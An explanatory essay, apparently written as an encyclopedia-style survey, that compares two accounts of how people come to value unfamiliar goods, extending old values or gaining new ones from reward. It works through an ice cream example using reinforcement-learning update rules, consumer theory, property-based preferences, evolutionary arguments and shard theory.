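# How people come to value unfamiliar things: extending old values or acquiring new ones

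## How a person can come to want something new

Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied how people come to value unfamiliar things, mostly under different names. A good is anything a person may want, whether a food, an object, an activity or a state of affairs. It is unfamiliar to anyone who has never experienced it, however many facts they know about it. For a simple example, suppose an adult who has never eaten ice cream accepts a bowl from a friend, enjoys it, and walks across town the following week to buy more. She now wants something she did not want, or did not seem to want, a week earlier. Where did her liking for it come from?

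Perhaps she already had the tastes she needed to value ice cream before the friend turned up, because she liked sweet food and fatty food. This is the generalising model, in which people value unfamiliar goods by applying values they already hold. Or perhaps she had no real attitude to ice cream until the first spoonful, and the pleasure of eating it gave her one. This is the updating model, in which people come to value an unfamiliar good when rewarding experience changes what they expect from it. The disagreement sharpened in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, where writers argued over what humans' liking for ice cream implies about the goals that training produces. Both accounts seem right about ice cream when stated loosely, so they first need to be stated more precisely.

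### Reward, value and values

The precise terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from rewards and penalties.

Reward is the brain's immediate signal that what is happening now is good or bad. Sugar produces more of it when a person is hungry than after a large dinner. The reward function is the rule that turns present events and bodily state into reward, and most of these models treat it as largely innate. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), following work by Singh and colleagues, gives an evolutionary explanation for this. An animal cannot observe how a meal affects the number of its surviving descendants, but it can learn from reward. Evolution should therefore favour reward functions under which seeking reward leads, on average, to leaving descendants across the environments in which the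 species has lived. Sugar and fat were presumably part of that selection, though ice cream was not.

A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation, a good or a plan will bring. A person deciding whether to buy ice cream in a shop uses this estimate, because the reward comes only when she eats it. The prediction error is the reward she received minus the reward she predicted, so it is positive when the ice cream is better than she expected and negative when it is worse.

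"Liking" and "wanting" mark roughly the same distinction. Sotala cites research by Kent Berridge suggesting that the two depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one and spare the other. In this research, liking is closer to how good the food tastes, and wanting is closer to appetite or craving. The woman who walks across town for ice cream shows that she wants it. Everyone, including her, infers that she likes it, and they are usually right.

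In this vocabulary a value is a number, which is not what people mean when they call honesty or family one of their values. Writers disagree about what in the brain, if anything, corresponds to values in this everyday sense. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, consider it clear that the reward signal is not itself our values. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that generalize across situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person then cares about for their own sake. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hold that values are influences on decisions that past rewards formed and certain contexts activate.

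*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "value function" in another sense, which causes confusion. It represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it, and calls the whole collection of pairs the value function. On that definition, if the woman would have judged ice cream well, she valued it before she had heard of it. Her first bowl could reveal that value but not create it. The definition may be sensible for some purposes, but it settles in advance whether she already valued ice cream. If "value function" means a learned estimate, the question stays open, because her estimate could be missing or wrong on the day the friend arrives.

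Below, "value" means the number in a learning model, and "values" means what a person cares about. A single taste can change that number, arguably without changing what the person cares about.

### The update rule

The simplest rule for learning a value from experience is

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r − V(x)]

where x is a good, V(x) is its current estimated value, r is the reward it has just produced, and the arrow means "becomes". The bracket holds the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the person corrects at once: at 0 she learns nothing, and at 1 she throws away her old estimate and adopts the latest reward in its place. Psychologists know this as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. Where reward comes several steps after a choice, the temporal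 difference form of the rule adds the discounted value of the next moment to the reward of the present one, and so, as *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains, learns by comparing value estimates at adjacent moments.

The rule does not specify V(x) before the first try. In *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman and Niv (2015) take as their central problem how to value an option that has never been tried. In the version they call naive, every untried option has a value of zero.

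A different answer uses features, which are properties that goods share, such as sweetness. Write φ(x) for the list of x's features and w for a list of weights, one per feature, recording how much reward the person has come to expect from each. Then

V(x) = w·φ(x)

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. When the reward arrives, the person corrects the weights and not the good's own entry:

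w ← w + α[r − V(x)]φ(x)

The same error changes the weight on each feature in proportion to how much of that feature was present, so the weights on absent features don't change.

The shared error has an odd consequence that has also been observed in animals. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it, and found that the rats learned almost nothing about the second cue. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats its discovery as the point at which learning theory turned from the pairing of events to the violation of predictions. In the feature form, the first cue already accounts for the whole reward, so the error is zero, and any update multiplied by that error is also zero.

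There is good evidence that brains compute something like the bracketed term. The founding study recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques, and 55 to 80 per cent of them fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Dudhabhate and Costa rank the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also list cases where the simple model fails. Many dopamine neurons that project to other regions show different patterns, and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. For the woman with the ice cream, the more important limit is that an error signal does not by itself determine whether the correction goes to an entry for ice cream or to the weight on sweetness.

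### One bowl of ice cream, worked three ways

An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose the woman judges food by three features, sweet, fatty and cold. From experience, she has learned weights of 0.6 for sweet, 0.5 for fatty and 0 for cold, so w = (0.6, 0.5, 0). Ice cream has all three features in full, so φ = (1, 1, 1). Eating it gives her a reward of 2.0, and her learning rate is 0.2.

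Suppose first that her weights are fixed. Before tasting, she predicts 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.1, which may well be enough for her to accept the bowl. The taste is then 0.9 better than she predicted, but afterwards she predicts 1.1 again.

Now suppose she stores a separate value for each good, starting at 0 for anything she has never had. The first bowl raises the value of ice cream from 0 to 0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 and leaves the other values unchanged. If the friend brings her fat-free frozen yoghurt the next day, she will be as indifferent to it as she was to ice cream before she tried it.

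In the final case, she can update her weights. She starts with a prediction of 1.1, like the woman with fixed weights, and meets the same error of 0.9. Multiplying that error by the learning rate gives 0.18. Since all three features were fully present, each weight rises by 0.18, to (0.78, 0.68, 0.18), and her prediction for ice cream rises to 1.64. The value she predicts for frozen yoghurt, which is sweet and cold but not fatty, φ = (1, 0, 1), also rises, from 0.6 to 0.96, though she has never tasted it.

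This last version of the woman both generalises and updates. Her old weights gave her a sensible estimate for ice cream before the first spoonful. The spoonful changed those weights, which improved her estimate, and the changed weights then applied to yoghurt too. The feature formula can produce all three versions of her, so nobody has to choose between the two models. If the learning rate is 0, the weights never move. If each good has only a private feature, such as "being ice cream" or "being frozen yoghurt", the weights become separate entries. The purely generalising and purely updating models are therefore endpoints, and people might fall anywhere between them, depending on how readily their weights move and how many features they think different goods share.

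The endpoints do make different predictions, which the following table sets out with the mixed case beside them. The numbers continue the same example.

| | Generalising endpoint (fixed weights) | Updating endpoint (separate entry per good) | Mixed case (updated weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tasting | She wants ice cream as far as its known features warrant: 1.1 | She has no view of it, whatever she knows about it: 0 | As with fixed weights: 1.1 |
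| At first taste | The reward may surprise her, but her wanting stays at 1.1 | Her wanting starts here: 0.4 | Her wanting rises from a level it already had: 1.64 |
| After ten bowls | Still 1.1 | Close to the true reward: 1.79 | At the true reward, to two decimals: 2.00 |
| Frozen yoghurt, untasted, after ten bowls of ice cream | Unchanged at 0.6 | Unchanged at 0 | Doubled, from 0.6 to 1.20 |

Neither endpoint is very believable if taken literally. With fixed weights, the woman's tenth bowl would exceed her expectations by exactly as much as her first, but people don't stay surprised by ice cream. With separate entries, she has no more reason to accept ice cream from her friend than to accept a bowl of chilled lard, yet most people who know what both are would choose between them before tasting either. Experiments on untasted goods test how far such choices go. Theorists use positive starting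 values for every entry to encourage exploration. This would get her to try the ice cream, but she would try the lard just as readily.

Beliefs about a class of options offer another way to the middle ground, besides shared features. Gershman and Niv give the example of a restaurant where someone has eaten many excellent dishes. That person can reasonably expect a dish they have not yet ordered to be excellent too, even if it has little in common with the others beyond the kitchen. In their model each option keeps its own value, but experience still generalises because a new option's value starts from what the person believes about options of that class in general. Each try then moves the value by a smaller step than the last. The more alike the person takes the options to be, the smaller those steps are from the outset, because experience with the rest of the menu already counts as evidence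 about the new dish.

The mixed case has its own weakness, because it credits features whether or not they contributed to the reward. One bowl of ice cream raised the woman's weight on cold from 0 to 0.18, so by the formula she should now value crushed ice slightly more. If she tries some and gets no reward, the error is −0.18 and the weight on cold drops to 0.144. Further experience corrects the weights as long as she encounters the features separately, but nothing would correct the mistake if cold always came with sugar and fat.

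The extra 0.9 could also come from sugar and fat being better together than the sum of the two, rather than from any single feature. A formula that adds up separate features can represent this only if its list includes a further feature for the combination. Someone who had never noticed the combination would have to add that feature, and this step resembles acquiring a new value more than anything else in the example does. A defender of the generalising model can reply that the innate reward function responded to sugar with fat all along, since it gave out 2.0 at the first taste. Both descriptions fit the same numbers. They differ on whether a person's values lie in the reward function, which the ice cream left unchanged, or in the learned weights, which it changed.

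### Learning a fact and changing what matters

How much a person wants something can also change while all the weights stay the same. Suppose the friend's bowl looks to the woman like whipped butter, cold and fatty but not sweet. She takes its features to be (0, 1, 1) and predicts 0.5. When the friend mentions that it is full of sugar, she revises the features to (1, 1, 1) and predicts 1.1. Her interest has more than doubled because she has learned a fact about the good, which changed φ. She still cares about sweetness, fat and cold as much as she did before, so w is the same.

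Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, attributes the two kinds of change to two learning algorithms that run continuously throughout a person's life. The first learns about the world and uses that knowledge to plan. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala knows more about the world but has the same desires as before. The second adjusts desires in response to reward. On this account, a person who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire, and a depressed person who no longer enjoys an old pastime may lose the desire for it. Byrnes adds that facts still affect decisions, because a decision depends on what a person expects to happen as well as on what they think is good. A change in what someone chooses is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that their values have changed.

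It is easy to tell a new fact from a new weight when a friend states the fact. It is harder with a first taste, which can provide both at once. The woman expected ordinary sweetness, a 1 on her scale. Suppose she tastes the ice cream and finds it much sweeter, a 2.5. With her old weights she would now predict 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, exactly the reward she got. Her estimate has risen from 1.1 to 2.0 after one spoonful, without any change in her weights. This is the generalising model's best way to avoid the absurd conclusion that she would always be surprised, because it lets experience matter a great deal as a source of information about the good being tried.

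Recording from the brain would not obviously separate the two cases. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats that were learning first about neutral cues and later about rewards. In both of the brain regions they recorded from, dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. If humans are similar, a burst of dopamine at the first spoonful could signal that the food is sweeter than expected as easily as that it is better than expected. The brain might still be learning two different things, facts and weights, even if both kinds of learning share a signal.

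Her attitude to other goods is more informative, if they are goods she already knows well. Frozen yoghurt is a poor test, because a woman who finds that ice cream is sweeter than she supposed may reasonably suspect that frozen yoghurt is too, and want it more without any change in her weights. Honey is a better test, because she has eaten it all her life and knows how sweet it is. If she only learned how sweet ice cream is, honey stays at 0.6. If eating the ice cream raised the weight she puts on sweetness, honey rises to 0.78, at least until she next eats honey and it falls again.

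## The view that existing values extend to new goods

Economists encountered this problem with new products. The usual theory of the consumer starts from a person's ranking of the goods on sale, so when ice cream is invented, the theory can't predict where she will rank it. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster 1976, first published in 1966) assumes instead that each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people have preferences over those characteristics. Ice cream is then a new mixture of characteristics she already has preferences about.

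For example, suppose a dollar buys either chocolate with 4 units of sweetness and 2 of fat, or cheese with 1 unit of sweetness and 5 of fat. The woman spends two thirds of her money on chocolate and a third on cheese, which gives her 3 units of each characteristic per dollar. Then a shop starts selling ice cream, and a dollar buys 3 units of sweetness and 4 of fat. Ice cream gives her the same sweetness and more fat for the same money. If she cares only about sweetness and fat, she will buy some, and an economist who had seen her old shopping could have predicted this before the ice cream went on sale. If the shop doubles the price, a dollar of ice cream buys only 1.5 units of sweetness and 2 of fat, so she does better with chocolate and cheese even though she likes everything about ice cream.

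Her preferences stay the same, and only what her money can buy changes. Lancaster, in *Change and Innovation in the Technology of Consumption*, therefore treated innovation as a change in how people turn goods into the characteristics they want.

### Preferences based on properties

Lancaster's consumer always cares about the same characteristics, but real people don't seem to. Someone who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food for its health benefits and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Dietrich and List (2010) give this example in *Where do preferences come from?*, where they seek a theory in which preferences like these can change while something underneath them stays fixed.

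In their model, each alternative has or lacks various properties. At any given time a person focuses on only some of these, and the set she focuses on, M, is her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, written ≥ below, which ranks combinations of properties. Her preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation fits all her motivational states, so that for any alternatives x and y

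she weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Their illustration uses four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. Suppose a person ranks them in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. When she has both properties in mind, she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet. When she is thinking only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference has reversed even though the weighing relation is the same.

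Dietrich and List prove that two conditions on preferences guarantee such a relation. The first is that she is indifferent between alternatives with the same salient properties (those in M). The second is that her preference between two alternatives stays the same when another property becomes salient that neither of them has. They also assume that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing just the properties they share. Under this assumption, her preferences meet the two conditions exactly when they are property-based.

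A stronger theorem covers newly salient properties that both alternatives have. If these never affect her preference either, and if every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, then her weighing relation can be separable, meaning that adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. Dietrich and List do not defend separability as a general rule, and ice cream is an example of why it might fail. A woman might find plain fat worse than nothing but still prefer sugar with fat to sugar alone. A weighing relation can rank the combinations that way without an extra property for the pairing.

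So she can rank an unfamiliar good as soon as she knows which of the salient properties it has. The first taste may still change her preferences. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) aims to model changes that come from experience but not from learning new information. Perhaps eating ice cream makes coldness salient to the woman for the first time, and she then prefers cold desserts to warm ones. The feature formula would represent this as a weight rising from zero, while Dietrich and List would say that she has started to attend to a property her weighing relation already covered.

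The two descriptions are no longer equivalent if her preference depends on the setting. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine will become salient inside and reverse his preference against drinking it. A weight he had learned and always applied would be the same outside the bar as inside.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that decision analysts already had a standard method for deriving preferences from combinations of attributes. Dietrich and List add the shifting focus. They mention only in passing that a person must first take on a weighing relation, which leaves a large gap in their account of where preferences come from.

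### The starting value of an untried option

People often don't know the features of a new good. They may know only where it comes from, as when a diner considers an untried dish at a favourite restaurant. Gershman and Niv work out how much a person in that position should value an option.

They explain their model with the problem of choosing whom to ask on a date. Each person has some probability of saying yes, and these probabilities may have something in common, for instance because most people already have dates. Let b be the general tendency to say yes. Person i has an individual probability, which comes from a distribution with mean b, and a number ρ sets how tightly the individual probabilities cluster around that mean. Suppose for now that the chooser knows b. After asking person i a total of C times and hearing yes R times, the best estimate of the probability that i will say yes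 is

V(i) = (R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

If the chooser has never asked a person, R and C are both zero and the estimate is b. The general tendency has the same effect as ρ earlier attempts with that person would.

Gershman and Niv then show that the ordinary prediction-error rule, a one-step form of temporal difference learning, gives the same estimates if V starts at b and the learning rate is 1/(C + ρ + 1). For example, if b = 0.6 and ρ = 5, the estimate starts at 0.6, and a refusal moves it by a sixth of the error, to 0.5. If the same person then says yes, it moves by a seventh of the new error, to 0.57. The formula above gives the same result: (1 + 3)/(2 + 5) = 0.57. A brain that learns from prediction errors could therefore generalise to untried options without a separate mechanism, as long as it had the right starting value.

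In practice the chooser also has to learn b. The model runs several copies of the rule, each starting from a different guess at b, and averages them, giving more weight to those whose guesses better fit the results so far. Suppose a diner thinks a restaurant is equally likely to be good, with b = 0.8, or poor, with b = 0.2. An untried dish is worth 0.5 to her. She then tries three different dishes and enjoys them all. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 at a good restaurant and 0.2³ = 0.008 at a poor one, so the odds are now 64 to 1 that the restaurant is good. The value of a fourth, untried dish therefore rises to 0.79.

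To see whether people reason like this, Gershman and Niv had fourteen Princeton undergraduates play farmers on six imaginary planets. The students knew that some planets were more fertile than others. On most trials they saw a picture of a fruit or vegetable and moved a slider between "sure loss" and "sure win" to show their gut feeling about whether it would make a profit there. New crops kept replacing old ones, so the researchers could look at students' predictions for each crop before they had seen any results for it. These first predictions rose steadily with the average payoff of the planet's other crops.

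The researchers fitted three models to all but one of the planets and tested them on the one left out. The Bayesian model did better than both a model that started every crop at zero and one that started every crop at the same positive value (p < .005 for the closer comparison). When the students had to choose between two crops from the same planet, they picked the better one 68 per cent of the time, so they were not just judging planets as a whole.

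A second experiment, with fifteen students and twelve planets, tested choices instead of predictions. Students chose between each new crop and a reference crop that succeeded half the time on every planet. The other crops succeeded 75 per cent of the time on fertile planets and 25 per cent on infertile ones. The better the earlier crops on a planet had done, the more often students chose a new one the first time they saw it. They were also more optimistic than their experience warranted. Even where earlier crops had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, they chose the new crop over the reference crop more than 40 per cent of the time.

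These results count against a simple account of generalisation in which the feature formula treats the planet as an extra feature with its own weight. Planet and crop would then share the credit for each reward, so a new crop, which has no weight yet, could never be worth more than the planet's average. The students' predictions exceeded that limit. A version that also gave each new crop a positive starting weight might fit the results, but Gershman and Niv's proposal that people form beliefs about classes of options explains them more naturally.

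The samples were small, though the two experiments had consistent results. A bigger limitation for understanding how people value unfamiliar goods is that the reward was always money. The students had to guess how likely a familiar reward was, not what an unfamiliar one would be like. Animals show a similar pattern with other kinds of rewards and punishments. Rats are less willing to approach new things after electric shocks, and laboratory rats are more drawn to novelty than feral rats, whose surroundings have presumably held more unpleasant surprises. Gershman and Niv think both facts fit the idea that animals use past experience to make inferences about things they have not tried.

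### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

A person can also value something immediately, even if it resembles nothing she has ever had. Paul de Font-Reaulx, the philosopher who wrote *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has never had to run away from a scorpion in the bedroom but is sure of not wanting one there. De Font-Reaulx is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, feels the same way. A scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, and we can safely assume the cousin cares about both.

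The general claim is that people's values are rationally related to one another. People want many things because they expect them to bring about or prevent other things that matter to them more fundamentally. Someone who knows a person's basic values and her beliefs about cause and effect can therefore work out what she would want in a situation she has never faced. De Font-Reaulx is mainly interested in machines that have to infer human values, but a person can reason the same way about her own values when she meets something new.

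The paper's appendix gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and the x's are the other outcomes it affects. For an outcome x that either happens or doesn't, the paper's definition of impact simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

which multiplies how much she cares whether x happens by how much she thinks o changes the chance of it.

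The paper illustrates this with a woman called Miriam and a flu vaccine. To make the good unfamiliar, suppose the vaccine is a new nasal spray that a clinic offers her. She values having flu at −10 and staying well at 0, and she believes the clinic's claim that the spray would cut her chance of flu from 20 to 5 per cent. The impact is therefore 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. If the spray stings a little, say r(o) = −0.2, she values it at 1.3. If she then learns that she is already immune, the impact drops to zero and she values the spray at −0.2, although she dislikes flu as much as ever.

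The probabilities have to measure causal effects. If people who get vaccinated also wash their hands more, they will catch less flu than others even if the vaccine does nothing. The full version of the method therefore uses the probabilities of what would happen if someone intervened to give Miriam the spray without changing the things that affect whether she gets it, such as how careful she is.

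Nearly all of the spray's value comes from its effects, whereas nearly all of ice cream's value is in r(o), which the formula takes as given. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. The argument explains very well how hating pain leads the man to value health and exercise, but not how anyone comes to like or hate something for its own sake, and a taste for ice cream looks like a liking of that kind. Extending the method to ice cream would require estimating r(o) in some other way, perhaps from features such as sweetness and fat.

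### An evolutionary argument

If some values are inborn, they may have evolved to be general enough to cover new goods. Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that animals evolved something like a utility function, rather than fixed responses to each situation, because it lets them respond well to novel and complex choices. A utility function is an internal scale that scores outcomes as better or worse. Such a scale can also require less information. An animal with a separate instruction for every pair among 100 foods would need 4,950 instructions, while an animal with a scale would need 100 scores and a way of picking the higher of two. Adding a 101st food would require 100 more instructions, or one more score.

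Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, states this argument mathematically. An individual must choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Vromen describes Robson's rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The individual alternates between the options, keeps a running tally of the difference in utility, and settles on the option that is ahead once the difference is large enough. If the utility scale reflects how each outcome affects the expected number of offspring, this rule is evolutionarily optimal whatever the payoffs are. Robson also shows that, conversely, any rule that is optimal for all payoffs must work as if it used that scale.

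The scale covers food as well as offspring because an individual has too few offspring to learn much from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare an option A, which produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, with an option B, which produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An individual who tries each once, commits to whichever produced more and tosses a coin if they tie will end up with B a third of the time, while one with an inborn preference for A will always choose A. The first type then averages 1.56 offspring per generation and the second 1.67, so in an asexual species the second line would be about twice as large as the first after ten generations. The inborn preference reflects the experience of many ancestors, but it can't convey present conditions, such as where the food is. Rayo and Robson (2012), in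 *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that this is why individuals do better when they pursue inborn goals using what they know locally.

Robson compares utility to the scoring system in the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not search most games to the end, so it scored positions by the pieces left on the board and a summary of how they were arranged. It could therefore evaluate positions that had never occurred in any game. Under the generalising model, people evaluate unfamiliar foods in a very similar way.

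Vromen objects that Robson's two-option problem is hard because the payoffs are uncertain, and that nothing new ever appears in it. Vromen also objects that Robson assumes the utility function whose evolution the argument is supposed to explain, and doubts that distant ancestors could have kept the running tally. Robson has some evidence on the last point from an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor. Great tits choosing between two uncertain food sources gave up some food early on to learn about them, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result.

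The objection about novelty is harder to answer. Robson's individuals learn what an option is worth by trying it, and their inborn scale works much like a reward function. Someone who holds the updating model could accept all of this. The argument favours the generalising model only if the scale scores recurring components, as Deep Blue's does. An animal could then use a component such as sugar to put a value on a new food before eating it.

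### Who picks the features?

Critics can reply that the generalising model could explain anything if its defenders are free to choose the features. Suppose someone who has always avoided bitter food starts to like black coffee. A defender can say that she had always valued alertness, or that she had always valued looking grown-up, choosing whichever fits.

Dietrich and List agree that their theory cannot determine which properties are salient to a person, and they leave that question to psychology. They deny that this makes the theory untestable, because modest assumptions would be enough to test it. One such assumption is that nobody can focus on more than three properties at once. Three properties that a food either has or lacks make at most eight combinations, so a person in any one motivational state can sort foods into at most eight ranks, and a ninth would refute the theory. Researchers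 could also specify in advance which observable contexts make which properties salient. This is a fair reply, but anyone who uses the theory then has to name the relevant property in advance, which in the coffee case means before the woman takes her first sip.

Gershman and Niv face a similar question about classes of options. Their students knew which planet they were on, but a new dish in a restaurant belongs both to a cuisine and to the class of dishes with anchovies, and each class might suggest a different starting value. Gershman and Niv say that how people learn which options to group together is an important question for future research. Robson's approach offers the firmest answer, because natural selection would have fixed at least the basic list, but that list would contain only features that made a difference to ancestors' offspring, or by-products of those features.

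### A feature she has never met

Suppose the friend's ice cream contains chilli and the woman has never eaten anything hot, so she has had no chance to learn a weight for the burn. She could give it a weight of zero and value the bowl as ordinary ice cream. She could treat it as something familiar, such as scalding her tongue, and refuse. Or she could reason like the diner in the restaurant: strange ingredients from this friend have usually turned out well, so this one probably will too. Gershman and Niv apply their model to options, not features, but it would work the same way for features and give her a sensible value before she tasted anything. However, it would give the same value to any other strange ingredient the friend might use, so that value wouldn't reflect anything about chilli in particular.

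An economist might say instead that she had preferences about every possible flavour from the start, and only learned from the first taste which one she was eating. Dietrich and List reject this as a general account. Standard Bayesian learning requires her to have given that flavour some probability beforehand, which she can't have done if she had never thought of it. This kind of learning also works by ruling possibilities out, so it doesn't easily explain preferences that switch back and forth between settings. And she would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely distinguished outcomes, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible.

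Their own account is that a new property can become salient. In their example, someone sees no difference between a café latte and an Australian flat white, so he is indifferent between them. Once he perceives a difference, he may well prefer one, and his underlying ranking need not have changed. On this account, the woman's weighing relation already ranked combinations that include the burn of chilli, and the first mouthful made that part of the relation relevant.

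But it is unclear in what sense she had already ranked a sensation she had never had. On the thinnest interpretation that Dietrich and List offer, the weighing relation is only a disposition: if the burn became salient to her, she would prefer ice cream that had it. Defenders of the updating model can agree, because they also think she was someone whose wants would change when she tasted chilli. If such a disposition counts as a value she already held, no experience could ever give anyone a new value, and the generalising model is true by definition. If it doesn't count, her liking for the burn is new, and the generalising model covers only the other things she likes about the ice cream. Its defenders can reply that plain ice cream doesn't raise this difficulty, since she had tasted sweet, fatty and cold things many times before.

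## The view that reward adds new values

Chilli suits the updating model better than ice cream does, because people disagree so sharply about it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) point out in *Value Internalization* that people in some places find spicy food painful, while people in others find food without spice bland. People also vary in how much they care about money, knowledge, fame or reaching an afterlife. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that some desires are innate but argue that such wide differences leave a large role for learning.

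The updating model can also explain where a person's first values come from, which Dietrich and List leave open, as does de Font-Reaulx. A person can only extend values she already has, so she must have got her first ones another way. On the updating model, she got them from reward, and she can keep getting new ones from reward all her life.

### How a baby comes to want juice

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a detailed version of this idea, which they called shard theory. They identify values with "shards", which are context-dependent influences on decisions. They hoped that studying people would help them understand AI systems. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

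The theory assumes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out wired more or less at random, so genes can't specify particular values there. The cortex learns about the world by predicting what the person will see, hear and feel next. Innate circuits deeper in the brain produce reward in response to simple events, such as sugar on the tongue, and reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

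Pope and Turner's main example is a baby drinking juice from a pouch. The sugar triggers reward, and the baby's brain reinforces what he was thinking and doing at the time, such as noticing the pouch and reaching for it. He is then more likely to reach for a pouch the next time he notices one. Later rewards strengthen longer routines, such as turning around to look for the pouch, or working out where it might be when he can't see it. Eventually he goes after juice in many situations, including some where he has never had any.

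The temporal difference rule is one way to quantify this. In an invented case, the baby always goes through the kitchen door, then gets hold of the pouch, then drinks. Drinking gives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the value of the next moment is multiplied by 0.9. The first drink raises the value of holding the pouch from 0 to 0.2. The door's value stays at 0, because holding the pouch was still worth nothing when he came through. On the second trip, holding the pouch is already worth 0.2, so the door's value rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. The pouch then rises to 0.36, and on the third trip the door rises to 0.094. The baby has begun to want to go through the door, although the door itself gives no reward.

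Pope and Turner think the baby ends up wanting juice itself, because the concept of juice was active in his mind when the reward arrived. He doesn't usually want reward as such. This would help explain why most people don't spend their lives chasing pleasure as directly as they can.

He will have other shards too, perhaps including one for playing with adults. When several shards are active at once, each makes him favour plans like those that led to its kind of reward in the past. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. If he keeps turning back and forth between an interesting adult and his bottle, the two shards may be about equally strong. *Shard Theory*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, suggests that sophisticated shards might behave as if they were negotiating, which could explain why people act against their better judgement.

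Shards can also form around other people. In CHAI's example, a person's reward centre responds to a friend's smile and reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Pope explains the human liking for ice cream in a similar way.

### Avoiding a desire before it starts

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that a pleasant activity leaves behind a "new desire in my brain", which he describes as mainly a gut reaction that the activity is good.

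Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes for fear of getting addicted, which is hard to explain with fixed weights. If a first cigarette could only teach Byrnes what cigarettes are like, it might be a pleasant surprise, but it couldn't create the craving Byrnes fears. Unlike the man in Dietrich and List's example who stays out of the bar, someone who has never smoked has no existing craving to guard against.

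Nicotine is a special case because it acts directly on the brain's reward system. Byrnes's other example is a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop because he expects it to leave him at peace with the world as it is. He could be wrong about that, but if he is right, the workshop would change what he cares about, and he already knows enough about himself to want to prevent that.

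### Feelings attached to concepts

Six years before shard theory, Sotala defined human values in similar terms, as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying positive or negative feelings. These feelings vary with context. For example, someone may find a familiar route home unpleasant when alone at night but be comfortable walking it by day.

The definition depends on a claim about how concepts form. Suppose an animal can reach a rewarding situation from any of four others. Sotala expects the animal to form a single concept covering all four, because they are alike in the way that matters for getting the reward. An AI system that DeepMind trained on Atari games did something similar. In Space Invaders, it developed similar internal representations for screens that looked different but had about the same value, and dissimilar ones for screens that looked alike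 but differed in value.

Feelings can then spread between related concepts. A person who fears snakes may refuse to go to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when someone might suggest going, and then about whatever leads to those occasions. The kitchen door acquired its value in the same way, except that the feeling was pleasant.

Sotala can also explain how an innate reward function could respond to situations our ancestors never faced. Emotions depend on how a person interprets an event, so events with nothing physical in common can produce the same emotion. Sotala quotes the psychologists Roseman and Smith, who imagine that people learn to make copies of themselves. A man who wants to do this but believes he has lost the ability will feel sad. If evolution made sadness unpleasant, he receives a negative reward from something entirely new. This helps the updating model, in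 which learning can begin only after a reward arrives. But the man would not feel sad unless he already wanted to copy himself, so the example also relies on an existing value.

### Finding out what matters

The philosopher Elijah Millgram reached a similar view without relying on any theory of the brain. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he argues that people can reason from experience to new ends, whereas many philosophers think that practical reasoning can only find means to ends a person already has.

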